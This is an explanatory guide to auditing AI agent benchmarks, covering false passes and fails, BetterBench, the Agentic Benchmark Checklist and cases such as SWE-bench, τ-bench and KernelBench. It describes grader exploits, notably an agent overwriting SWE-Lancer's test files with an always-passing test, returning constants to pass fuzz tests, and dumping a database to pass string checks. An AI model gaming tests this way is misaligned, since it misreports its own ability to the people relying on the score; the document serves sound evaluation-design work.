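# Checklists and Review Protocols for Agent Benchmarks and Task Suites

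## How an agent benchmark scores a task, and how the score can be wrong

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks that measures what an AI system can do over many steps, such as editing files, running commands, using websites or dealing with a simulated customer. Software scores the result of each task, usually as pass or fail, and the main score is the share of tasks passed. Developers report these scores with new models, and some safety decisions draw on them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one coding benchmark as an input to the Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for tracking dangerous abilities in its models.

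Older tests of language models mostly compare a short answer with an answer key. An agent benchmark also needs a working environment, and it may score a code change or an altered database, for which many different results could be correct. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found task flaws in seven and scoring flaws in seven. Since 2024, researchers and laboratories have published scorecards, checklists and labelling protocols for catching such flaws. To use them, reviewers need some understanding of what a task consists of and what a correct score would be.

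### The parts of a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the 2,294 tasks in *SWE-bench* from the history of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) and kept accepted ones that resolved an issue (a bug report or a request) and changed the project's tests.

The task django-10973 comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Its instruction is a short issue by the developer Bowring, *Use subprocess.run and PGPASSWORD for client in postgres backend*. Django's old code passed a database password to another program through a temporary file. Bowring proposed using an environment variable instead, which is a named value that one program gives another when starting it. The task's environment is a working installation of Django's code from just before the fix. The agent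 reads and changes that code with tools such as a command line and a file editor. The tools can affect the score a good deal. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on a 300-task subset ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the software around the model.

The gold solution is the change that Django's maintainers accepted, *Fixed #30173 -- Simplified db.backends.postgresql.client*. SWE-bench splits each such change into edits to the program, which become the gold patch, and edits to the test files, which become part of the grader.

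The grader runs two sets of tests, neither of which the agent sees. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in. In the Django task, one of these tests replaces the function that launches the other program with a stand-in that records the password it receives, then checks that the password is correct. The old code calls a different function, so the stand-in never runs and the test fails. The second set contains regression tests, which pass both before and after the fix and catch a patch that breaks something else. A SWE-bench task runs a median of 51 regression tests. An agent resolves the task only if every test in both sets passes.

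A grader also includes the code that reads the test results, and this code can fail on its own. SWE-bench extracts results from a text log. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the extraction code had mistaken a remark in the log, "Regression for #9362", for the name of a test. The paper's corrected version of the code changed the recorded test lists of 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset that software engineers had screened for OpenAI.

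Jimenez and colleagues ran each task's tests before and after the gold patch and dropped any task in which no test went from fail to pass. This shows how the grader scores the untouched code and the gold patch, but an agent's patch nearly always differs from both.

### Task validity and outcome validity

A pass reliably shows that an agent has the tested ability only if two conditions hold, and their usual names come from Zhu and colleagues. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task. Without task validity, an agent may solve the task without having the ability, or have the ability and still be unable to solve the task. Without outcome validity, the grader may pass an agent that failed or fail one that succeeded.

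A failure of outcome validity produces a false pass or a false fail. In a false pass, the grader accepts incorrect work. For example, the task seaborn-3010, from a plotting library, requires a curve-fitting function that handles missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The original test removes values from the same rows in both inputs. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from each input separately and raised an error if the resulting lengths differed. The patch passed the test, even though it crashes whenever only one input has missing values.

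A false fail occurs when the grader rejects a correct solution. In pylint-4551, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the gold patch introduced and the issue never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails before any check runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as a typical case. Jimenez and colleagues foresaw the problem and excluded tasks whose tests call newly created functions, but pylint-4551 got through both their filter and OpenAI's later human screening.

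A task is not valid if an agent can pass it without the ability it is meant to test. τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct final state is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. An agent may also pass a task from memory. OpenAI showed that GPT-5.2, given a snippet of one task description, could reproduce the essentials of the gold patch. If a model submits a correct patch from memory, the grader should pass it, but the score is poor evidence that the model can find bugs. A task is also not valid if a capable agent has no way to finish it. This happened in WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, because of limits on how often an agent could use the websites.

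Some flaws fit under either condition, depending on how the reviewer defines the task. The issue behind scikit-learn-14520 reports that a library ignores a setting called `copy`, but the test passes only if the code issues a deprecation warning in one exact wording, which the developers settled in a discussion the agent cannot see. A reviewer who thinks the issue text defines the task will conclude that the test is too strict and produces false fails, and will loosen it. A reviewer who thinks the test defines the task will conclude that the instruction is incomplete and the task close to impossible, and will rewrite the instruction.

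The Django task shows that reviewers can disagree about whether a patch is wrong. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) counts 25 agents' patches for it as false passes. Unlike the gold patch, these patches do not convert the password to text before passing it on, so a password stored as a number would crash them. The original test tries only text passwords. But Bowring's issue does not mention numeric passwords, and the lines that Django deleted show that the old code would have crashed on them too. On a strict reading, the 25 patches met the issue's requirements and broke nothing that had worked, so a new test with a numeric password would wrongly fail them. A reviewer has to decide what the task requires before counting false passes, and cannot do so from the gold patch alone.

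### How the errors add up

Suppose a share c of an agent's attempts is correct. Let a be the false-pass rate, the share of wrong attempts that the grader accepts, and b the false-fail rate, the share of correct attempts that it rejects. The observed score is then

score = c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a

Suppose a grader passes 20% of wrong attempts (a = 0.2) and fails 10% of correct ones (b = 0.1). If half the attempts are correct, correct attempts add 0.45 to the score and wrong ones add 0.10, for a total of 0.55, which is five percentage points too high. If 90% are correct, they add 0.81 and the wrong ones add 0.02, for a total of 0.83, which is seven points too low.

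| Truly correct (c) | Added by false passes | Lost to false fails | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

False acceptances and false rejections cancel when the true success rate c equals a/(a + b), where a is the false acceptance rate and b is the false rejection rate. With a at 20% and b at 10%, this happens when c is two-thirds. The total score is then exactly right even though the grader has misjudged 13% of the attempts, so a plausible total is not evidence that the grader is accurate. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of graders, therefore reports false acceptances and false rejections as separate rates, and separately counts cases in which a grader returns no valid verdict. Grading errors also shrink the measured differences between agents.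 At these rates, a true gap of ten percentage points is measured as seven.

As models improve, false fails become the main scoring error, because only correct work can be wrongly failed and better models produce more of it. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. It judged 82 of them (59.4%) so flawed as to be extremely difficult or impossible. Those 82 tasks made up 16% of the benchmark, at a time when the best agent failed 19% of it. The flawed tasks and the failed tasks are not the same set, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model had seen the fixes in training. The 59.4% rate also doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark, because the auditors chose tasks that models tended to fail.

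A benchmark can have both kinds of flaw. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of the harder SWE-Bench Pro, found some tests that were too strict and others that accepted incomplete fixes. It estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, so by that estimate at least a tenth of the tasks were both broken and passed.

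Published error figures are often not a or b. Yu, Cao and colleagues ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches by thirty leading agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified, and rejected 2,184, or 19.78%. That is the share of passing patches that were wrong, whereas a is the share of wrong attempts that pass. Thirty agents on 500 tasks make 15,000 attempts, so 3,959 had failed the original tests. If all of those were wrong, there were 6,143 wrong attempts and a was about 0.36. The true value is higher if some of the original failures were correct, and lower if the stronger tests rejected some good patches, as they may have done in the Django task.

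Anyone who knows a and b can solve the formula for c, which gives c = (score − a)/(1 − a − b). Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it for AI judges (language models that do the grading). It requires a sample with trustworthy labels to estimate the two rates, and it assumes that the rates stay constant across everything being graded. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own use of the method. The assumption looks weak for agent benchmarks, because flaws belong to particular tasks and agents differ in how often they benefit from them. Under the stronger tests of Yu, Cao and colleagues, the leading agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, while the runner-up fell from 77.4% to 65.4% and moved ahead. A correction that used the same a and b for every agent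 would have missed this change in order.

### When the score trains the model

A training environment has the same parts as a benchmark task, but the score serves as a reward. The model makes many attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes an automatic pipeline that turns GitHub issues into tasks for either training or evaluation. The pipeline produced 269 valid tasks from 671 issues at an average cost of $0.045 each, which is too little to pay an engineer to read them.

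False passes and false fails can cancel out in a benchmark total, but not in training, where each one affects the model separately. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) notes that a false fail withholds credit from good work and can slow learning, while a false pass may reinforce bad work, though the paper measures neither effect. The share of wrong work that the grader accepts, a, will probably also rise during training, because if the model happens on a kind of wrong work that the grader accepts, reward makes that kind more common. The extreme case is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, by overwriting the test files with a test that always passes. Someone can withdraw a false benchmark score, but rewarding the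 same exploit in training would teach the model to overwrite tests.

### Four kinds of instrument

Reviewers have four kinds of instrument for finding these flaws. A whole-benchmark scorecard awards points for how the developers designed, documented and maintain the benchmark, such as whether the code is public and whether results include a measure of uncertainty. A reviewer can fill in much of it without opening a task. An item checklist consists of specific yes-or-no questions about how the tasks and graders are built, such as whether the agent can reach the reference answers. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist of Zhu and colleagues, the source of the two validity terms, is an item checklist. It records one answer per question for the whole benchmark, so a "yes" that is true of the design can still be false for a particular task.

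Per-task re-annotation closes that gap but takes much more work, because people must read each task with its tests and label what is wrong with it. What they find depends on what they are asked. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI asked annotators whether the issue was clear and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. In one task, from the algebra library SymPy, the issue describes a function that crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the new test checks that expression. An annotator reasonably gave the test the best possible rating, because no correct fix would fail it.

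In an adversarial test, someone writes deliberately wrong work, or has a model write it, and submits it to the grader. For the SymPy task, this could be a patch that returns the expected answer for this one expression but leaves the bug in place. The new check would accept that patch. A wrong patch that passes proves that the grader is flawed, which no checklist answer can do. If every attempt fails, the reviewer learns only that those particular attacks do not work.

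## Scoring a whole benchmark with BetterBench

A review can begin with a whole-benchmark scorecard, which needs little more than the developers' paper, website and code repository. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) presents one with 46 criteria and applies it to 24 benchmarks. The scorecard covers AI benchmarks in general, and agent benchmarks are a small part of its range. *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* (Reuel, 2025) traces the project to Reuel wanting to build a benchmark and finding only one blog post on how to do it well.

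### Where the criteria came from

BetterBench started with the literature on benchmarking in AI and other fields, such as bioinformatics and environmental science. It then drew on interviews with more than 20 people, including policymakers, model developers, benchmark developers, model users and AI researchers. The interviews had no fixed questions, but each interviewee saw the criteria at some point and commented on them.

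The authors used this material to divide a benchmark's life cycle into five stages: design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. They scored a practice only if benchmark developers control it, the authors and interviewees agreed it was good, and an outsider could check it without relying much on context. They set no criteria for retirement because most of the benchmarks they looked at were still in use.

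Some of the practices that failed this filter are very important for agent benchmarks. BetterBench covers gameability (how easily someone can raise a score without improving the tested ability) in a paragraph of unscored advice. It lists construct validity (whether a test measures what it is meant to) as an open problem, because judging it would take experts in each subject. The scorecard therefore omits, by design, both reward hacking, which is a case of gameability, and task validity, which is close to construct validity.

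### Points and averages

The table gives examples of the criteria at each stage, with the average score of the 24 benchmarks.

| Stage | Criteria | Examples | Average (0–15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 14 | Defines the tested ability; explains how the tasks represent it; involves domain experts; reports human and random performance; has a validated automatic grader | 10.8 |
| Implementation | 10 | Public evaluation code; a script that replicates the published results; a unique marker in the files, so that model developers can filter them out of training data | 6.2 |
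| Documentation | 19 | Limitations; how annotators labelled the data; exact metrics; statistical significance; licence | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | 3 | Working code within the past year; replies to bug reports within three months; a contact person | 9.6 |

A benchmark gets 15 points for meeting a criterion fully, 10 for meeting it partly, 5 for acknowledging the issue without addressing it, and 0 otherwise. Each criterion also has its own written rule. For the replication script, a benchmark gets 15 points if the script reproduces every result in the paper, 10 if it reproduces some of them, and 5 if the paper only mentions replicability. Scorers can mark a criterion "not applicable", which removes it from the average.

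To calibrate the rules, three authors independently scored the same benchmark and rewrote any rules they had interpreted differently. At least two authors then scored each benchmark separately and agreed on a final score. A third would have decided if they had failed to agree, but this never happened. The paper does not report how often the scorers agreed before discussing their scores, although one of its criteria gives full marks only to benchmarks that publish agreement between annotators.

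The scorers used only material that the benchmark's developers had released. This keeps the procedure manageable but excludes outside audits. If an independent team had shown that a benchmark's tests accept wrong patches, the benchmark's BetterBench score would have stayed the same.

For each stage, the score is the plain average of the applicable criteria. The design average stands alone as the design score, and the other three stages combine into a usability score:

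usability = total points from the three stages / number of applicable criteria in them

A stage with more applicable criteria therefore has more weight. BetterBench treats an average of 10 or more as a sign of a reasonably good benchmark.

This formula gives documentation the most weight. If every criterion applies, documentation has 19 of the 32, or nearly 60% of the usability score. A benchmark with full marks for documentation and maintenance and zero for implementation would score 22 × 15 / 32 = 10.3, which passes BetterBench's threshold even though outsiders couldn't get the code or the data. It is therefore better for a reviewer to keep the stage scores separate.

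### What the 24 benchmarks lacked

Of the 24 benchmarks, 16 test foundation models (large general-purpose models, such as language models) and 8 test other systems, such as game-playing agents that learn by trial and error. On average, the benchmarks scored highest on design and lowest on implementation. The foundation-model benchmarks averaged 5.5 on implementation, which is lower than the average for all 24.

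Replication was among the worst problems. Seventeen benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their published results, four had one for only some of the results, and three had one for all of them. Fourteen neither ran the same model more than once nor reported any statistical uncertainty, so readers can't tell whether a two-point lead is real or due to chance. Only three displayed a build status, an automatic sign that the latest version of the code runs.

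MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, had the lowest overall score, 5.5. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scored 11.0. Developers of leading models had been reporting results on both without mentioning the difference in quality, and the UK AI Safety Institute's evaluation software included both. Benchmarks that scored low on design tended to score low on usability, with a correlation of 0.69.

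The BetterBench website overstates one of the paper's results. It claims statistically significant quality differences "within and across both categories" of benchmark, but in the paper, the difference in average scores between foundation-model benchmarks and the others is not statistically significant.

### Forty criteria or 46

Reuel and colleagues' abstract on the conference's proceedings page gives 40 practices and 25 benchmarks, but the full paper has 46 practices and 24 benchmarks in both the preprint and the proceedings version. The full paper's figures are the ones to cite, and its appendix lists all 24 benchmarks by name.

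The number 40 comes from the checklist for developers in the paper's appendix, which has exactly 40 items. The six scored criteria missing from it all concern data: a permanent identifier, standard metadata, preprocessing, annotation, representativeness, and a standard documentation format. Reuel and colleagues most likely added these six late and never updated the checklist or the abstract on the proceedings page. The figure of 25 benchmarks also remains in a flow diagram in the proceedings version, so they probably dropped one benchmark later.

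The stage counts in Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), a policy brief by the same authors, add up to a third total, 47. The BetterBench paper lists statistical significance under implementation in its overview and under documentation in its scoring guide, and the brief seems to count it twice.

### The developer checklist and the repository

The 40-item checklist is for developers to use before release. Each item takes a "yes", "no" or "not applicable", with a written justification. BetterBench describes the checklist as minimum quality assurance. Reuel said in the 2025 talk that benchmark creators had adopted it widely, but gave no numbers. A developer who can answer "yes" to every item could still lose points on the six data criteria, so a reviewer should use the scoring guide instead.

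The scores are in a public online repository. According to BetterBench, clicking a benchmark's row shows its score on every criterion with an explanation. Developers can submit a new benchmark with a completed checklist, and anyone who disagrees with a score can request a re-assessment.

BetterBench planned to keep adding benchmarks, but there is little sign that this has happened. In September 2026 the website's front page still gave the total as 24 and had a banner inviting visitors to a conference in December 2024. The table behind it may have changed, but it is safer to treat the scores as a record of 2024. Their age matters most for maintenance, because full marks for working code depend on an update or a stated check within the past year. A benchmark that scored 15 on that criterion in 2024 could score zero today. Anyone relying on a published score should rescore the three maintenance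 criteria.

### Two worked examples

Of the 24 benchmarks, AgentBench is the closest to the agent benchmarks described earlier. It tests language models in environments such as an operating system, a database and an online shop. SWE-bench, WebArena and τ-bench are not among the 24. In the proceedings paper's bar charts, AgentBench ranks fifth on design, second on documentation and fifth on maintenance, though some close scores could be ties. It ranks tenth on implementation, where the average score was only about 6.

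These ranks show that AgentBench's developers explained and maintained it well, and that its code and replication materials need a closer look. They don't show whether its graders are correct. The scoring procedure did not instruct scorers to attempt a task or read a grader, so it would not reveal a database task that accepts a wrong query.

The paper includes one completed developer checklist, which its authors filled in for BetterBench itself. Of the 40 answers, 28 are "yes", 12 are "not applicable" and none is "no".

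Some of these answers are generous. The authors marked the replication script "not applicable" because they promised to release the code on publication, yet they gave the build status a "yes" for the same reason. They marked peer review "not applicable" because the paper was still under review, but their scoring guide gives 5 points in that case. The "yes" for documenting normative assumptions has no justification.

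Such choices can change a score substantially. If a "yes" is worth 15 points, BetterBench averages a perfect 15 on the four implementation items it treats as applicable to itself. Giving 5 points each to the promised script and the promised build status would lower that average to 11. The "not applicable" answers are therefore the ones to read first in a developer's completed checklist.

### How a benchmark with broken tasks would score

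If every task in a coding benchmark had the flaw of pylint-4551, where the tests call a function whose name the agent has no way of knowing, the grader would reject nearly every correct solution. The developers could still meet 45 of BetterBench's 46 criteria in full without fixing any task. For example, they could define the tested ability, consult experts, publish the code, report error bars, document their annotation process and answer bug reports within three months.

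The remaining criterion, the validated automatic grader, offers less protection than its name suggests. An automatic grader gets 10 points with no validation and 15 if the developers describe how they validated it and what they found, even if the findings are poor. A scorer could reasonably accept SWE-bench's before-and-after check of each task's tests as validation, although that check can't reveal the flaw in pylint-4551. A stricter scorer who gave 10 points would lower an otherwise perfect design score from 15 to 14.6.

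Two other design criteria, on reporting scores for human performance and random guessing, can help a reviewer find broken tasks, but only if the reviewer looks at the scores themselves as well as the points awarded for reporting them. If skilled people fail most of the tasks, the tasks may be impossible. For an agent, the closest equivalent to random guessing is doing nothing, which gets a high score on τ-bench's airline tasks. Developers who reported such a score would get 15 points for disclosing it, but a reviewer should treat it as a reason to inspect the grader.

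All of this is consistent with the stated purpose of the scorecard. Reuel and colleagues offer it as a minimum standard, state that it cannot establish whether a benchmark suits a particular use, and leave construct validity to subject experts. For example, GPQA was one of the better-scoring benchmarks, but in a 2025 talk Reuel doubted that 448 multiple-choice questions in three sciences could support the claims about "graduate-level reasoning" that AI companies were basing on them.

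BetterBench also acknowledges that equal weighting lets developers collect points from the easiest criteria. A licence file counts as much as a validated grader. The paper argues that even a developer who does only the easy things ends up with a better benchmark. That argument is fair for usability but weaker for validity, because a high score may increase trust in a benchmark whose tasks nobody has checked.

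The paper's appendix suggests that regulators could accept benchmark results as proof of compliance only if the benchmark had reached a certain BetterBench score. The score is too limited for this use. Such a rule would usefully exclude benchmarks that nobody can reproduce, but it would admit the imaginary coding benchmark above and give no remedy to a developer whose model failed that benchmark's impossible tasks.

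### A code checklist and the official guides

*How Should I Build A Benchmark?* (Cao et al., 2025) is a narrower checklist, with 55 criteria for coding benchmarks. Cao and colleagues applied it to 274 coding benchmarks and found that the developers of nearly 70% had taken no measures to assure data quality. They also found duplicated items and incorrect reference solutions and tests in some highly cited benchmarks. The checklist is therefore the better complement to a task review for a coding benchmark, while BetterBench covers other kinds of benchmark and publishes graded scores. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist also has reporting items that overlap with both.

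Government guidance is mostly for people who run benchmarks rather than build them. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft guide called AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as voluntary, covering both language models and agents, and intended mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems. Its three parts cover setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. A BetterBench score would be most useful in the first part, when an organisation is choosing between benchmarks.

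A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, covers how to measure statistical uncertainty, which 14 of the 24 benchmarks did not report. It tests a family of statistical models on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. These statistical models measure uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods and also estimate each item's difficulty. The difficulty estimates could help a reviewer decide which tasks to inspect first, since a grader that rejects correct work makes an easy task look hard.

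The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to build evaluations or interpret their results. Many of its practices apply to agents too, but it leaves agent-specific problems, such as configuring the sealed-off environment in which an agent works, to other guides, including AI 800-2.

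## Reviewing tasks and graders with the Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is for reviewers who open the tasks and read the graders, neither of which BetterBench requires. Zhu and colleagues released it in July 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later that year. It has 43 yes-or-no items: ten on task validity (T.1 to T.10), 20 on outcome validity (O.a.1 to O.i.1) and 13 on reporting (R.1 to R.13). The official wording is on one web page, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, which numbers the outcome, task and reporting items I, II and III instead of O, T and R.

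### Where the items came from

Zhu and colleagues listed 78 benchmarks that eight AI companies had cited when releasing models between January 2024 and March 2025, or that had won awards at peer-reviewed conferences. They studied 17 agent benchmarks from this list. They also drew on evaluation frameworks, other researchers' reports of flaws, software testing literature, and their own experience building benchmarks.

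An appendix traces nearly every item to its source. For example, the item on keeping agents away from the answers (T.5) comes from good practice in CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, and from a security flaw in SWE-Lancer. The checklist is therefore largely a record of mistakes that people had found by early 2025. Zhu and colleagues accept that it may be incomplete, and that more capable agents may cause problems it does not cover.

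### Task validity: T.1 to T.10

Items T.1 to T.3 concern tools. The reviewer checks that the instructions state the version of every tool (T.1). KernelBench, in which agents write fast code for graphics processors, fails this item because its default prompt omits the version of CUDA, the programming platform for those processors, so an agent could write code that works on one version and fails on another. If a task depends on an online service, the reviewer checks that the service stays available (T.2) and that the evaluation stops or handles the error if the service becomes unavailable (T.3). WebArena fails both items. Its copy of Reddit limits how often an agent can use it, and an agent that hits the limit may fail the task.

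T.4 to T.6 concern the environment. Under T.4, the reviewer looks for data left over from earlier runs. BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, does not reset its database between runs or make it read-only, so one agent's changes could alter the results of later queries. Under T.5, the reviewer looks for any way the agent could access the answers. KernelBench runs the reference code and then the agent's code in the same process, so the agent's code can read the correct result from leftover memory. T.6 requires a setup that does not change over time. Tasks that fail this check usually depend on a live website.

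T.7 to T.10 concern the tasks as built. The reviewer checks that someone has verified the reference answers (T.7) and confirmed that each task is solvable (T.8), and that the benchmark includes an oracle solver, a program that solves every task automatically (T.9). BIRD fails T.8 because nobody fully checked its questions for ambiguity. One question asks for facts about the country with the smallest population. If several countries tie, one reasonable query returns all of them and another returns only one, and the grader will reject whichever result differs from the reference.

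For coding tasks, Zhu and colleagues count the gold patch as the oracle solver. A passing gold patch shows only that the grader accepts at least one answer, not that an agent could find one. In pylint-4551, the gold patch passes because the patch's author also chose the function name that the tests call. To answer T.8 properly, a reviewer needs someone to attempt the task with only the information the agent gets.

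The official wording of T.10 requires that the implementation have no vulnerabilities that would let an agent pass without doing the task, which no reviewer can fully confirm. The paper's text gives the more practical instruction to run some agents and inspect surprising results. Easy tasks that agents keep failing may be impossible, and there may be a shortcut if agents succeed only on the hard ones.

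### Outcome validity, by type of grader

A reviewer answers only the outcome items that match the benchmark's graders. If the benchmark has several types of grader, the reviewer uses several rows of the table below.

| Grader | Items | What the reviewer checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | O.a.1–2, O.b.1–3 | Equivalent wordings and extra words pass; negated answers, lists of every possible answer and lucky guesses do not | An agent passes some τ-bench tasks by printing the whole database |
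| AI judge | O.c.1–2 | Evidence that the judge is accurate, consistent and in agreement with people; resistance to manipulation | WebArena's judge accepts a wrong travel time |
| Unit tests | O.d.1–2 | Someone has verified the tests; a measure such as code coverage supports their quality | The seaborn-3010 test misses a crash when only one input has gaps |
| Fuzz tests (automatically generated inputs) | O.e.1–3 | Inputs include edge cases and all relevant variations, and they affect the output | KernelBench never varies the shape of the data |
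| End-to-end tests (whole user workflows) | O.f.1–2 | Tests exercise all the relevant code and give the same result every time | SWE-Lancer's fixed time limits can fail correct work on a slow machine |
| State matching | O.g.1–3 | The reference covers every correct end state; the check also covers things that should not change; trivial changes do not pass | OSWorld does not notice extra, harmful changes |
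| Answer matching | O.h.1–2 | The task states the answer format; guessing rarely works | A parser expects "Answer:" but the instructions never mention it |
| Quality measure | O.i.1 | An agent cannot raise the metric without doing the work | None among the ten benchmarks assessed |

A string-matching grader that compares the whole reply with the reference tends to reject correct answers that are worded differently, while one that looks for the reference anywhere in the reply tends to accept wrong answers that contain it. The reviewer should read the task instructions before calling a rejection a false fail, because Zhu and colleagues treat ignoring a stated format as a real failure.

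The measures in O.d.2 need careful interpretation. One of them, code coverage, is the share of a program's code that the tests run. The seaborn test runs the curve-fitting function on data with missing values, so the function could look well covered. But the test lacks a case where only one input has a missing value, and code coverage does not measure whether such a case is included.

Two KernelBench tasks show why fuzz inputs must affect the output. One task computes relu(x − 2), which is x − 2 when x is above 2 and zero otherwise. If the random inputs all lie between 0 and 1, the correct output is always zero, and code that always returns zero passes. Including inputs above 2 would fix this. The other task computes the mean of a softmax, a function that turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1. Their mean is always 1/n, so code that returns this constant is correct for every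 input. Changing the inputs can't fix this task, so the benchmark needs a different one.

### Reporting: R.1 to R.13

Zhu and colleagues included reporting items because some flaws are unavoidable, especially with AI judges and software tests. Under R.1 to R.6, the reviewer checks for public data and evaluation code, protection against contamination, plans to update the tasks, and a clear statement of which ability and which kind of system the benchmark measures. Under R.7 to R.9, the developers report what they did about known flaws, how those flaws might affect the scores, and by how much. R.10 to R.13 require measures of statistical uncertainty, advice on interpreting the scores given the flaws, a non-AI baseline such as human experts, and the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

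As an example of full reporting, Zhu and colleagues rewrote the report for BIRD. A check of 500 tasks had found that 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. They used this rate to calculate an adjusted success rate for each agent, with a 95% confidence interval, and advised readers to use the interval instead of the raw score. The top agent's interval overlaps with those of the next twelve, so they say it could rank anywhere from first to thirteenth.

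Developers shouldn't copy the calculation as it stands. With e as the error rate and p₀ as the measured score, the adjusted rate is

adjusted rate = e + (1 − 2e)p₀

This assumes that a pass and a fail are equally likely to be wrong. It lowers the top agent from 74.9% to 69.1% and raises the bottom one from 6.3% to 16.5%. But a wrong reference query usually makes the grader reject correct answers, because an agent gets a false pass only if it produces the same wrong result as the annotator. So the top agent's true rate is probably higher than 74.9%. The Rogan–Gladen formula, with both error rates set to 11.65%, puts it at 82.5%. A better report would estimate the false-pass and false-fail rates separately.

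### Scores of ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks, chosen for popularity and to cover every type of ability. They scored each applicable item one if it was satisfied and zero if not, then averaged the scores in each part. The project website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, adds an overall score, which is the unweighted average of the three part scores.

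| Benchmark | Type of task | Outcome validity | Task validity | Reporting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions | 100 | 90 | 92.3 | 94.1 |
| CyBench | Hacking challenges | 100 | 100 | 69.2 | 89.7 |
| GAIA | Questions for a general assistant | 100 | 60 | 53.8 | 71.3 |
| τ-bench | Customer service | 50 | 100 | 46.2 | 65.4 |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | 66.7 | 80 | 46.2 | 64.3 |
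| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | 50 | 80 | 53.8 | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software issues | 50 | 100 | 30.8 | 60.3 |
| BIRD | Database queries | 50 | 60 | 46.2 | 52.1 |
| WebArena | Using websites | 50 | 40 | 46.2 | 45.4 |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics processors | 0 | 80 | 53.8 | 44.6 |

Of the ten benchmarks, seven scored below 100 on task validity, seven on outcome validity, and all ten on reporting. Four benchmarks lacked an oracle solver, the most common failure on task validity. On reporting, nine gave no score for a trivial agent, nine gave no measure of statistical uncertainty, and nine had no plan for updating their tasks.

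A benchmark can score below 100 because it lacks safeguards, even if no one has found a broken task. Daniel Kang, a co-author of the checklist, wrote in the blog post *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* that seven of the ten benchmarks "contain shortcuts or impossible tasks", but the item scores support a weaker claim. MLE-bench is one of the seven only because its prompt omits the versions of tools such as Python. GAIA lost points for unstated tool versions and rate limits, missing error handling and the lack of an oracle solver. The assessments identify no actual shortcut or impossible task in either benchmark.

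The claim that 80% of the benchmarks fail to acknowledge their weaknesses has a similar problem. Only four failed R.8, which requires a discussion of how flaws might affect the results. Eight failed R.11, which covers advice for interpreting flawed scores, and the 80% figure probably comes from that item.

### The agent that does nothing

τ-bench has a perfect score for task validity, yet it contains the best-known flaw that Zhu and colleagues found. An agent in τ-bench talks to a simulated customer, follows a written company policy, and looks up or changes records in a database. The grader compares the final database with a reference. For some tasks it also searches the agent's replies for required text.

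When a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, a competent agent looks up the ticket, sees that the policy forbids a refund, and refuses. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and the task has no required text, so an agent that does nothing also meets both conditions for a pass.

Such requests make up 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, three points less than doing nothing. The slides for Zhu's conference talk, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, list the same 35% for o3-mini-high, a later OpenAI model trained to reason before answering.

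The do-nothing agent compares even better with real agents on τ-bench's measure of reliability, the chance that an agent passes a task in all k attempts. A real agent's score usually falls as k rises because it sometimes makes mistakes, but doing nothing gives the same result every time, so the do-nothing agent's score stays at 38% for any k.

String matching adds a smaller flaw because 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks require text copied directly from the database. An agent that prints the entire database passes these tasks and the refusal tasks, scoring 40% on airline and 9.6% on retail.

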